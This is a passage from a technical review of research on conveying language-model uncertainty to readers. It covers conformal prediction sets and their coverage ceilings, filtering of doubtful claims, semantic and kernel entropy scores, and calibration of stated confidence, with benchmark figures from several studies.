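| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| AmbigQA | 66.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |
| AmbigInst | 93.5% | 85.9% | 93.5% |

Coverage reached 90% in only two of the 18 results. In 16 of the 18, it equalled the matchability rate to three decimal places. The exceptions were Qwen and Ministral on AmbigInst, where coverage fell short of matchability rates of 100% and 88.0% respectively. On SimpleQA with Gemma, a researcher who inserted the true answers by hand could have reported coverage near 90%, but a user would have found the right answer in about one set in five.

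Coverage matched the ceiling because, in most of these tests, more than 10% of the calibration questions had no matching answer, which raised the threshold so high that it admitted almost every answer. In a larger analysis that included two bigger Qwen models and weighted only for ambiguity, 97.7% of the sets contained every cluster the model had produced, so calibration removed almost none of the model's distinct answers.

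For the same reason, the weighting had little effect. Varying λ from 0 to 100 changed the size of only 3.6% of test sets. CAELUM's sets averaged roughly 2.2 clusters across four ways of splitting the data, about the same as sets from the version that didn't account for ignorance. The ambiguity measure was also poor at identifying questions that the benchmarks label as ambiguous, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. These results give no good reason to think that readers could use CAELUM's sets to tell ambiguous questions from ones the model can't answer.

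Azizi also tried a crude rule that usually returned only the most common cluster. On PopQA with Ministral, CAELUM's sets averaged 3.57 clusters and covered 48.7% of questions, while the crude rule's sets averaged 1.12 and covered 44.7%. With CAELUM, a reader would have to consider about two and a half more answers per question to gain four percentage points of coverage.

The length of a set can be misleading. When asked which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses, Qwen3-8B answered Antwerp 72% of the time and Madrid 28%. The reference answer is Amsterdam, so the two-item set doesn't contain it. When asked who directed *Touching the Void* and two other films, the same model gave the right name, Kevin Macdonald, in 96% of its answers and two wrong names once each. This set is longer, with three items, even though the model's answers were far more consistent.

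### More samples, larger models and looser matching

Taking 50 answers per question instead of 5 raised the match rate by 3.0 to 13.8 percentage points where it had been below 90%, but with diminishing returns. Going from one answer per rewording to two added 2.2 points on average, while each of the last two answers added only 0.3 points. Even with 50 answers, no model Azizi tested this way had a match rate above 57.2% on PopQA.

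Using a larger model also helped only modestly. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B answered the same 2,104 questions with the same number of samples, and the share of questions with a match rose from 61.1% to 66.0%. The gain was 13.5 percentage points on AmbigQA but only 1.6 on SimpleQA, where the larger model matched 36.6% of the references. The small models also tended to fail on the same questions. Any two of the three main models had the same outcome, match or no match, on about 81% of questions. Adding a second small model's answers would therefore probably produce a match for only a minority of the questions that lacked one.

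These rates depend on the matching program, which was lenient. A slight overlap in wording with the reference was enough for it to accept an answer, as was a sentence-encoder similarity above 0.4. It may have accepted wrong answers, so the reported coverage may be too high. Azizi checked whether it had also rejected correct answers by giving 4,118 apparent failures to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which found 168 further matches. A second Gemini model agreed with only 73 of them. Nobody checked the accepted matches in a similar way.

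The results come from a single-author preprint and cover only short answers that a program can compare with a reference. The models are also far from the strongest available in 2026. Azizi tested no model with more than about 35 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini is the only commercial model that Azizi, Quach et al. or Shahrokhi et al. tested. A frontier model would probably answer more PopQA and SimpleQA questions correctly, so the percentages in the table don't show the limits of current systems.

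The AmbigInst results suggest what would change with a stronger model. Qwen3-8B matched every reference on the held-out questions, and the calibrated sets averaged one cluster with 93.5% coverage. Once a model fails on fewer than 10% of questions, the threshold can exclude clusters, and the choice of scoring rule matters more. With Ministral on AmbigInst, for instance, changing λ altered the size of 37.2% of the sets. The ceiling would remain even with a stronger model, and it would fall again whenever users asked harder questions than those in the benchmark.

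### Detecting that the right answer is missing

If the sets can't include the missing answers, the software might at least warn the reader. Azizi trained a detector on 15 features of the question and the sampled answers, including the question's length, the spread of the answers over clusters and the share of samples in which the model declined to answer. For each combination of model and benchmark, he trained the detector only on the other combinations. He tested it on 29 combinations, excluding one where no answers were missing.

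The detector's AUROC was 0.780, so it gave a question with a missing answer a higher risk score than one with a present answer 78% of the time. The measure of ignorance alone had an AUROC of 0.696, and the Good-Turing estimate only 0.550. However, the detector had an advantage because its training data could include the same questions answered by other models. Its AUROC fell to 0.751 when Azizi also removed every model from the same family, although the training data could still include the same questions answered by models from other families.

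An AUROC describes only the ranking. To issue warnings, the software also needs a cut-off, and at a cut-off that caught 90% of the missing answers, the detector also flagged 54% of the questions whose answers were present. Azizi set the cut-off by calibration, aiming for 90% coverage with warnings counted. A warning here means adding the "everything else" label to the set, and it counts as covering the answer only if the answer really is missing. These are averages over the 29 combinations:

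| Rule for adding the label | Sets with the label | Share of labels that were right | Coverage with labels counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi's detector | 45.9% | 56.9% | 92.4% |
| Measure of ignorance alone | 50.6% | 48.1% | 91.8% |
| Good-Turing estimate | 87.8% | 37.1% | 98.9% |
| CPQ's calibration step | 84.8% | 38.4% | 98.7% |

Ordinary coverage in this experiment was 65.2%. Correct warnings accounted for the other 27 points of the detector's 92.4%. The detector also put the label on about 19% of all sets when the right answer was among the samples.

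The bottom two rows have the highest coverage and the least informative labels. CPQ's calibration step added the label to every set in 24 of the 29 combinations, so the label couldn't separate good sets from bad ones in those combinations. The comparison tests only part of CPQ, because Azizi gave every rule the same 50 answers and didn't reproduce the step that decides when to stop querying.

A system could also try to predict which questions it can answer before it samples anything, and guarantee coverage only for those. Azizi shows that if a share ρ of the selected questions are unmatchable, coverage among the selected questions can't exceed 1 − ρ, and the calibrated sets guarantee at least 1 − α − ρ. With a strict cut-off, his predictor selected only the 19.2% of questions that looked safest, and 16.1% of those were unmatchable, so coverage among the selected questions could not exceed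 about 84%.

Sending hard questions to a larger model helped little. When small models passed PopQA questions to Qwen3-32B, at most 1.3% of the questions that would otherwise have carried the warning label got a covered answer and no label. On SimpleQA, calibration never led to a question being passed on. These results fit the finding that the larger model had many of the same gaps.

### A covered question is not an answered one

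In all these tests, the program counts a set as a success if any answer in it is right. The program already has the reference answer or the test cases, so it never has to choose from the set as a reader does. The coverage figure is the same whether a reader given {Antwerp, Madrid} with an "everything else" label looks the museum up or decides that the label is a formality and picks Antwerp.

Choosing from a set is harder when the answers are long. A set can contain up to 20 X-ray reports, and it counts as a success if at least one has the right 14 labels. A radiologist would have to compare each report with the image, and could have written a new one in that time. GPS can return up to 25 solutions to a maths problem, which may only confuse a reader who can't check them.

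The labelling experiments can't fill this gap, because their labels came from a known list and coverage was usually above 90%. The sets in these benchmark tests often omit the right answer and contain no clue to what it might be.

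## Benchmark tests of uncertainty attached to parts of an output

A reader given ten sampled reports may find that none is wholly correct. Another approach gives the reader one text and attaches the uncertainty to its parts. Software can then delete a doubtful claim, make it vaguer or leave a visible gap.

### Filtering claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced claim-level filtering, which splits a text into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes the claims that score too low. Calibration sets the cut-off so that, in at least a fraction 1 − α of texts, every remaining claim is correct.

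Suppose a patient asks about psoriasis and the model's answer makes five claims, with these invented scores:

| Claim | Score | Cut-off of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis is a chronic inflammation of the skin | 0.95 | Keep |
| It isn't contagious | 0.90 | Keep |
| Stress can make it worse | 0.70 | Keep |
| It often affects the scalp | 0.60 | Delete |
| A vitamin cream cures it | 0.30 | Delete |

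The filter removes the false claim about the cream, but also a true one about the scalp.

The cut-off is calculated from calibration texts in which someone has already marked each claim true or false. Each text supplies one number, the highest score among its false claims, because the cut-off must reach that score to remove them all. For example, a text with true claims scored 0.92 and 0.45 and false claims scored 0.58 and 0.20 supplies 0.58. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) states this rule and assigns minus infinity to a text with no false claims, since any cut-off is safe for it.

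With 99 calibration texts and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of the texts' highest false-claim scores. By the usual rank argument, the highest-scored false claim in a new text falls at or below the cut-off with a probability of at least 90%, in which case all the false claims in that text are removed.

The 90% standard applies to whole texts, so it is harder to meet for long ones. The more false claims a text contains, the more likely it is that one of them scores high. Long reports therefore require a higher cut-off, which removes more true claims along with the false ones.

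### How a shorter text stands for a set

Mohri and Hashimoto show that a filtered text defines a prediction set, which contains every statement that implies the text. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" and "Lincoln was born in Louisville, Kentucky". The text is correct exactly when the set contains the full correct answer.

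The prediction set here contains every statement that implies the text, so deleting a claim from the text enlarges the set. Every statement implies an empty text, so an empty text corresponds to a classifier's list of all possible labels. Nobody has to write the set out, because the text defines it, just as two endpoints define an interval.

Shortening a text also avoids the matchability ceiling that limits sets of sampled answers, because some shortened version is always correct, even if it is the empty one. When the model can't produce a correct answer, the text gets shorter and coverage stays at its target.

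*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats the kept claims themselves as the prediction set. That set shrinks as the user asks for more reliability, whereas ordinary prediction sets grow, as does the set in Mohri and Hashimoto's interpretation.

### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 inputs from each of three benchmarks. They checked the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research. To score a claim, they sampled five more answers to the same prompt and counted how many contained it.

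The filter improved biographies most. About 25% of the original biographies were free of errors (the paper's introduction gives 30%), and the filter raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, it raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. For maths problems, the gain was similar, and the filter removed only about 10% of the claims. With only 25 texts for calibration, however, the share of correct texts had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across calibration sets.

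Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, ran a much larger test on 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They found that a single cut-off gave error rates that varied with the popularity of the person's Wikipedia page. This familiar weakness of marginal coverage matters because readers are least able to spot mistakes about obscure people.

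Their remedy lets the cut-off depend on features of the prompt. They fit a quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the calibration scores from those features, and prove that the target holds within each group the user names in advance. With this change, the filter kept more claims in biographies of popular subjects and fewer in biographies of obscure ones. But the confidence scores separated true from false claims so poorly that Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per biography.

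On medical questions, with a 90% target and no errors allowed, a filter that scored claims by how often they recurred kept an average of 24% of them. A learned combination of four scores, intended to save more text, kept 39%, so even this filter deleted most of the claims.

The guarantee can also vary between answers. For each medical answer, the software estimates the level at which about 70% of the claims can stay, then reports that level with the text. When Cherian and colleagues asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed almost all of the answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. The levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the texts were free of errors. The output is readable again, but the patient has to decide whether a 63% chance of an error-free answer is good enough.

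### Steps that depend on each other

Deleting claims one by one can break an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution that calculates the slope of a line in two ways and sets the results equal. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deleted the second calculation but kept the step "Setting these equal", which a reader can't check without both results.

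Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require coherent factuality, meaning that each step must follow from the question, accepted background facts and the steps before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps rely on which. The software removes every step whose estimated risk is above a cut-off, along with any step that relies on a removed one. Calibration sets the cut-off as high as possible without leaving flaws in too many of the shortened solutions.

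On MATH, this method kept close to 80% of the steps at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of them at 85% coherent factuality. When a GPT model solved the problems unaided, 28% of its solutions contained errors. When the researchers gave it coherently filtered solutions to complete, its error rate fell to 10% at α = 0.05 and 14% at α = 0.15. With solutions from the original filter, the rates were 26% and about 19%, respectively.

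*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may be unavailable. The objection is only partly right. If people judge the shortened solutions directly, the guaranteed minimum requires only exchangeability, and a poor graph makes the filter delete more than it needs to. But it takes less work to label calibration data by checking each step separately and using the graph to identify what that step depends on. With this approach, an error in the graph can weaken the guarantee.

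Labels that took little effort to collect gave the target rates on MATH when Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked the results by hand. Some rates missed their targets on a second set of reasoning problems, and GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions. Its graphs for biographies were nonsensical because most facts about a person's life don't follow from one another.

### Making a claim vaguer

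Deletion has little to offer when the whole answer is one fact. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, replace a precise claim with a vaguer one:

1. Sample 100 answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and add others in order of similarity. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because neighbouring dates are easier to describe together.
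3. At several stages, have a language model write one statement that fits all the answers added so far and excludes the rest.
4. Use calibration questions to choose how large a share of the 100 answers the statement must cover.

The last step uses Learn Then Test, the framework behind Quach and colleagues' stopping rule, because a statement written for a larger group isn't always more likely to be true.

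The reader sees one sentence instead of a list, and that sentence can be right even when every sampled answer is wrong. For example, if a village school opened in 1901 and the model's sampled answers are 1899 and 1903, "around 1900" is still correct.

Jiang and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and had GPT-4o write the vaguer statements. On SimpleQA and on 4,289 Google queries, accuracy rose as the statements became less specific, and it stayed within the range guaranteed by calibration. Telling Llama itself to be less specific worked worse. It tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" however confident it was.

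In these accuracy figures, a vague statement counts as correct if it agrees with the reference. The paper reports that a small model beat GPT-4o on SimpleQA, where GPT-4o scored 38.2%, but this compares the small model's vague answers with GPT-4o's precise ones, so it doesn't show that the small model knew more.

The guarantee does not stop a statement from becoming useless. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to do the rewriting in one step. Given "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" and a high confidence setting, it replaced the date with "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". At a lower setting it kept the year, which a reader could use. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at both settings, so it had learned to treat familiar facts differently.

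### Programs with holes

Code is already divided into parts, since a compiler reads a program as a syntax tree whose branches are complete units, such as a list or a condition. *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, 2023) replaces uncertain branches with holes, written "??", that any code can fill. The partial program represents every program that can be made by filling its holes.

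In one example, a database query should link three tables, but the model linked only two. The method kept the parts that count the records and select the country, and replaced the faulty link with "JOIN ?? ON ??". The correct query is one of the possible completions of this partial query.

The software starts with the model's best program and adds up the improbability the model assigned to each piece. It then searches for a few branches to remove that bring the total for the remaining code below a limit while losing as little code as possible. Lowering the limit can only remove more code, so the sets are nested and calibration can set the limit.

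Khakhar and colleagues tested their method on database queries and Python programs with a target error rate of 15%. It removed about 45% of the syntax tree for queries and 55% for Python. In each case, this was roughly ten percentage points less than a simpler method that removed the least likely piece at each step. Allowing the removed code to leave more than one hole made little difference.

The method still removes a lot of code. The model's best query was right about 70% of the time, so deleting every wrong query completely would have removed only about 30% of the code. The method must therefore have removed a good deal of correct code too. One reason may be the test of correctness, which compares syntax trees and so rejects a working program that differs in form from the reference. The models also date from 2022 or earlier, and a stronger one would probably need smaller holes.

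Unlike a filtered text, a program with a hole shows the programmer where something is missing. Khakhar and colleagues didn't test whether programmers find this useful, and they say user studies are needed.

### Intervals for images

Software that sharpens a blurred photo of skin can give an interval for each pixel's brightness, because brightness is a number and a true image exists. Suppose the software estimates a pixel's brightness as 120, with a typical error of 10. Conformal risk control can use photos with known sharp versions to choose one multiplier for all such errors, so that, on average, at most 10% of an image's pixels fall outside their intervals. A multiplier of 1.5 would give this pixel an interval from 105 to 135.

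The 10% allowance applies to the average over all pixels, so the intervals could meet it while missing every pixel of a mole that fills only 2% of the photo. The intervals also don't show which brightness values occur together, and many combinations within them would look like noise. A doctor could more easily use an interval for an attribute, such as "the mole is 4 to 6 mm wide", but the software would then need a reliable way to measure that attribute in every calibration image.

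An image generated from a text prompt has no correct version, so a pixel interval has no true value to cover. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead controls a property of the whole image. It generates images from a progressively altered prompt and calibrates how far to alter it so that the chosen image is unlikely to copy one from the training data. This method does not show users which parts of the image to doubt.

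### Correct because empty

An empty text always counts as a success because it contains no false claims, even though it doesn't help the reader. An abstention in Shahrokhi and colleagues' method also always counts as a success.

Mohri and Hashimoto's reply is that their filter usually shortened texts instead of emptying them. With α = 0.2, most biographies lost about half of their claims. Rehman and Yeh's results from October 2026 are much less favourable. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B on three question sets. The models searched Wikipedia up to three times before answering, and the filter then scored each claim by its similarity to the passages they had found. These are the results at a 95% target:

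| Model and questions | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among non-empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 38.7% | 27.1% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21.0% | 11.8% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60.2% | 39.1% | 94.6% |

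For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the filter removed nearly all the bad answers but also most of the good ones. After filtering, about 98% of outputs counted as fully supported, but about 83% of all outputs were empty. The share of questions that received an answer with some content and no unsupported claims fell from 65% before filtering to about 15% after.

The scoring rule probably explains much of this. Similarity shows that a claim and a passage are about the same thing, but a passage can closely resemble a claim it contradicts. The calibration sets also had only 30 answers each. At a 95% target, the formula gives rank 30, so the cut-off was the highest score of any unsupported claim in the set, and a single bad claim could determine it. Each test used only 60 questions, so the percentages could change considerably with more data. Still, using a newer model didn't fix the problem.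 Rehman and Yeh are right to report the share of non-empty answers alongside the share of supported ones.

### Omissions the reader can't see

A filtered text can mislead even when every remaining claim is true. When Mohri and Hashimoto asked GPT-4 about John Estes, it produced a list of four men with that name and a note that more information was needed. The filtered version describes only Sleepy John Estes, a blues musician, so it reads like a complete answer and no longer shows that the request was ambiguous. Someone who wanted the American football player would receive facts about the wrong person.

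Deletion can also remove the qualification that makes a statement safe to act on. "Most adults can take this drug" may be true, but a patient also needs the warning "Do not take it during pregnancy". In mathematics, deletion may remove the final answer. At α = 0.1, only 64% of the error-free solutions in Rubin-Toles and colleagues' test contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter.

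Software could mark each deletion. It could also keep doubtful claims and highlight them, but the benefit would then depend on how readers respond to the highlighting. Replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one at least keeps the topic in the text. None of these methods can add a fact that the model never mentioned, because the guarantee covers only what the text says.

### The splitter and the fact-checker

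The guarantee also depends on the programs that divide a text into claims and judge them. *JointCQ* (2025) requires the extracted claims to follow from the source text, cover all the checkable facts and make sense on their own. If a program extracts "It was published in 1994" without naming the book, a fact-checker may approve the claim because it is true of some other book.

The share of claims kept also depends on how a splitter divides sentences. Dividing "She was a Canadian journalist born in Toronto" into "She was a person", "She was Canadian" and so on adds easy claims, which raises the share without preserving more information. The 80% of steps kept in mathematics therefore can't be compared directly with the 39% of claims kept in medicine.

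After filtering, a language model usually merges the remaining claims into prose. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that this step neither adds nor removes a claim, and they suggest showing the separate claims beside the text so that users can check this.

Mohri and Hashimoto's proof allows any definition of correctness that the user can apply accurately. Checking by hand comes closest to meeting that condition, but it limited their test to 150 texts. For the medical questions, Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check its own claims against reference answers, many of which were also written by a language model. Each model in Rehman and Yeh's test also checked its own claims. When a model checks itself, the same error that produced a false claim may lead it to mark that claim as correct.

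Suppose 90% of filtered texts pass the fact-checker, but 5% of those contain an error it missed. If every text it rejects is wrong, only 85.5% are correct. Conformal calibration can't detect this difference, because it uses the same fact-checker's labels. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) therefore compares the labels from its judge, the small model GPT-5 nano, with human labels. Such a comparison on a random sample shows how far the stated rate could be from the true one, but it requires people who can recognise the errors the model misses.

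## Benchmark tests of entropy scores, stated confidence and summaries of possible answers

Software can leave a model's answer unchanged, rather than filtering it, and show how uncertain it is with a score computed from repeated samples, a confidence level that the model writes into its answer, or a short summary of the answers the model might have given. The reader then doesn't have to work through a list of candidates.

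### Semantic entropy

A model that doesn't know an answer often gives a different one each time someone asks. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn this variation into a score:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same semantic cluster if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
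3. Estimate the probability p of each cluster and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

The main version estimates p from the model's token probabilities. A discrete version uses the share of answers in each cluster, so it also works when those probabilities aren't available.

Take the village school that opened in 1901. If seven of ten answers say 1901, two say 1887 and one says 1912, the discrete entropy is

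−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Ten answers with ten different years would score 2.30 nats. Ten answers of 1887 would score 0, and so would ten answers of 1901, so a low score shows that the model's answer is stable but not that it is right.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The method doesn't help with errors that a model learned from its training data and repeats every time.

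One benchmark test covered six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions on trivia, biomedicine, web searches and simple arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Entropy computed over wordings instead of meanings had an AUROC of 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations had 0.687. P(True), a method that shows the model its own samples and uses the probability it assigns to its answer being true, had 0.698.

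These figures count every wrong answer, including the consistent ones that the method can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations made up a large share of these models' errors. That share may be smaller for stronger models. Using three sets of factual questions, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, measured how often a model gave the same answer every time it was asked a question. This rose from 7% of questions for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 50% for the largest, and reached 71% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Semantic entropy is 0 on all of those questions, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

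*Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same criticism, using an example of five identical wrong answers. Its conclusion that semantic entropy measures only aleatoric uncertainty is too strong. When a model guesses among five years for the school's opening, the entropy is high because the model doesn't know the year. Semantic entropy misses a model's ignorance only when the model keeps giving the same answer.

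### Long answers and near matches

The result also depends on how the answers are clustered. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The software put them in different clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

Longer answers make this worse, because two paragraphs rarely imply each other in full. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that the number of clusters rises with answer length. If each of ten answers has its own cluster, the discrete score is 2.30 whatever the question, so it can't be used to rank questions by uncertainty.

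For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into claims. A language model writes questions that each claim would answer, the original model answers each question three more times, and the software averages the entropies of the answers across each claim's questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly or using a version of P(True). But P(True) was slightly more accurate once the software rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims.

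Another remedy is to measure how similar two answers are instead of only testing whether they mean the same thing. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, build a matrix of the similarities between sampled answers, divide it by the number of answers and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues, numbers that here show how far the answers differ in independent ways. With two answers of similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Unrelated answers (s = 0) have an entropy of 0.69, the same as two equal clusters. The entropy falls to 0.33 at s = 0.8, which might suit the two BSkyB dates, and to 0 at s = 1.

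Nikitin and colleagues compared methods on 12 versions of open models and five sets of questions. Their best version won most of the pairwise comparisons with each older method. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 2 70B Chat, with margins of error of about 0.03:

| Questions | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
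| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The new method clearly beat semantic entropy, but it clearly beat P(True) only on TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, which fits these results for a 70-billion-parameter model. Elaborate measures of spread may therefore have less of an advantage over simply asking a strong model. Neither study tested a model recent enough to settle this.

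### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

One way to tell ambiguity from ignorance is to compare several versions of a model, but training many large language models costs too much. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, describe a substitute that Hou and others proposed in 2024. As in Azizi's method, the software samples answers Y to several clarifications C of a question X. It then splits the total entropy into two parts:

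H(Y | X) = average of H(Y | X, C) + I(Y; C | X).

The first part counts as ignorance and the second, called mutual information, as ambiguity. The usual reading is the reverse, because mutual information usually measures disagreement between versions of a model, which points to ignorance. Here it measures disagreement between versions of a question, which points to ambiguity.

Suppose the question about South Africa's capital is clarified to mean the seat of the executive, parliament or judiciary, and the model always names the right city for each. The answers don't vary within a clarification, so all 1.10 nats of entropy count as ambiguity. Now suppose three rewordings of the village school question each produce the same three years equally often. All 1.10 nats then count as ignorance.

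The split fails if rewording the question changes the model's guess. If each rewording reliably produced a different wrong year, the software would count the variation as ambiguity, even though the question has only one answer.

Walha and colleagues replaced the clusters in this formula with the kind of entropy that Nikitin and colleagues use, and report better estimates of ambiguity and total uncertainty than earlier methods. Azizi adapted the same calculation to weight his prediction sets, but its ambiguity component was only slightly better than chance at finding questions that the benchmarks label as ambiguous. Separating ambiguity from other uncertainty therefore isn't yet reliable enough to decide whether a user should clarify the question or look for a source.

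### What one number leaves out

An entropy score is quicker to read than a prediction set and works for answers too long to display side by side, but it doesn't show the alternatives. A reader who sees "0.80" can't tell that the competing years are 1887 and 1912, and a doctor can't tell whether melanoma was among the model's other answers.

Entropy scores can also rank cases in an unhelpful order. Ten answers split 8, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.64, while ten split 7 and 3 have an entropy of 0.61. The 7–3 split scores lower even though it has a more serious alternative to the leading answer.

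There is no coverage guarantee without a set that could contain the answer, but conformal calibration can still provide a guarantee about the score. Dobriban shows how to choose a cut-off so that a system abstains on at most a chosen share of prompts. With 99 calibration prompts and a limit of 10%, the system abstains when a new score exceeds the 90th smallest calibration score, and the limit follows from the usual rank argument. Calibration is easier because it needs no correct answers, but it limits only how often the system abstains. A system could answer 90% of prompts and get most of them wrong. A limit on errors would require calibration questions with known answers.

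### Stated confidence

A model can also write "I'm 80% sure" or "this is very likely". This needs only one answer and no access to token probabilities.

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how well such statements are calibrated. It groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a stated confidence of 90% and 40 with a stated confidence of 60%. If 45 of the first group (75%) and 24 of the second (60%) are correct, the gaps are 15 points and 0 points, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

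Stated confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. If the same model had given 69% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, since it got 69 of the 100 answers right, but the reader could no longer tell the safer answers from the riskier ones. Researchers therefore also plot accuracy against confidence to see whether the model's stated confidence varies.

Models that state their own confidence may give nearly the same figure for everything. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Harsha and others in which models explained their reasoning and stated an average confidence of 94%, however good the explanations were.

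### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

A long text makes many claims, and a reader may need an answer that no single sentence states. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore test the reader's forecasts instead of the text. Someone reads a paragraph, sees a related question and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated.

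Researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, in two stages. In the first, they sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model merge them into one that stated confidence according to how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the merged paragraph would include those percentages. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly. In the second stage, a program imitating a reader used Llama's paragraphs to forecast answers, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability the program gave to the right answer.

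This reward favours confidence that matches how often the answer is right. Suppose the leading answer is right 60% of the time and there is only one alternative. A paragraph that leaves the reader 60% confident in the leading answer earns an average of 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67. One that leaves the reader 90% confident earns −0.98, because the added penalty when the answer is wrong outweighs the gain when it is right.

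On TriviaQA, both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from those of a version of Llama trained only for accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The same was true for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions that were not in the training data. Individual claims in biographies were also better calibrated. GPT-4 was far more accurate than the trained Llama but had a similar calibration error, so knowing more and judging one's own knowledge are partly separate skills.

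In the biography test, the trained model made vaguer claims, which Band and colleagues say helps explain why more of its claims were correct. Band and colleagues told all readers to ignore their prior knowledge, so the forecasts measure what the text conveys, but not what a doctor would conclude from the text and her own examination of the patient.

### Finding the right words for a known number

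Calling an outcome "unlikely" requires estimating its probability and choosing words that fit the estimate. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested only the choice of words. They gave nine models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates and asked them to choose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for certainty. They varied the average risk, how tightly the estimates clustered, and the context, using six contexts that included floods, cancer and restaurants.

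The calibration score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when stronger phrases go with higher numbers and drops when a model leaves some phrases unused. For likelihood, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and always chose the same phrase for the same input. Its choices were within about eight percentage points, on average, of the values experts attach to those phrases. The next best, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78, and most of the small open models did much worse.

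GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 for certainty, and no model exceeded 0.40. The models did no better when they were given the exact average and degree of clustering, which left them nothing to compute. All nine chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" for nearly everything.

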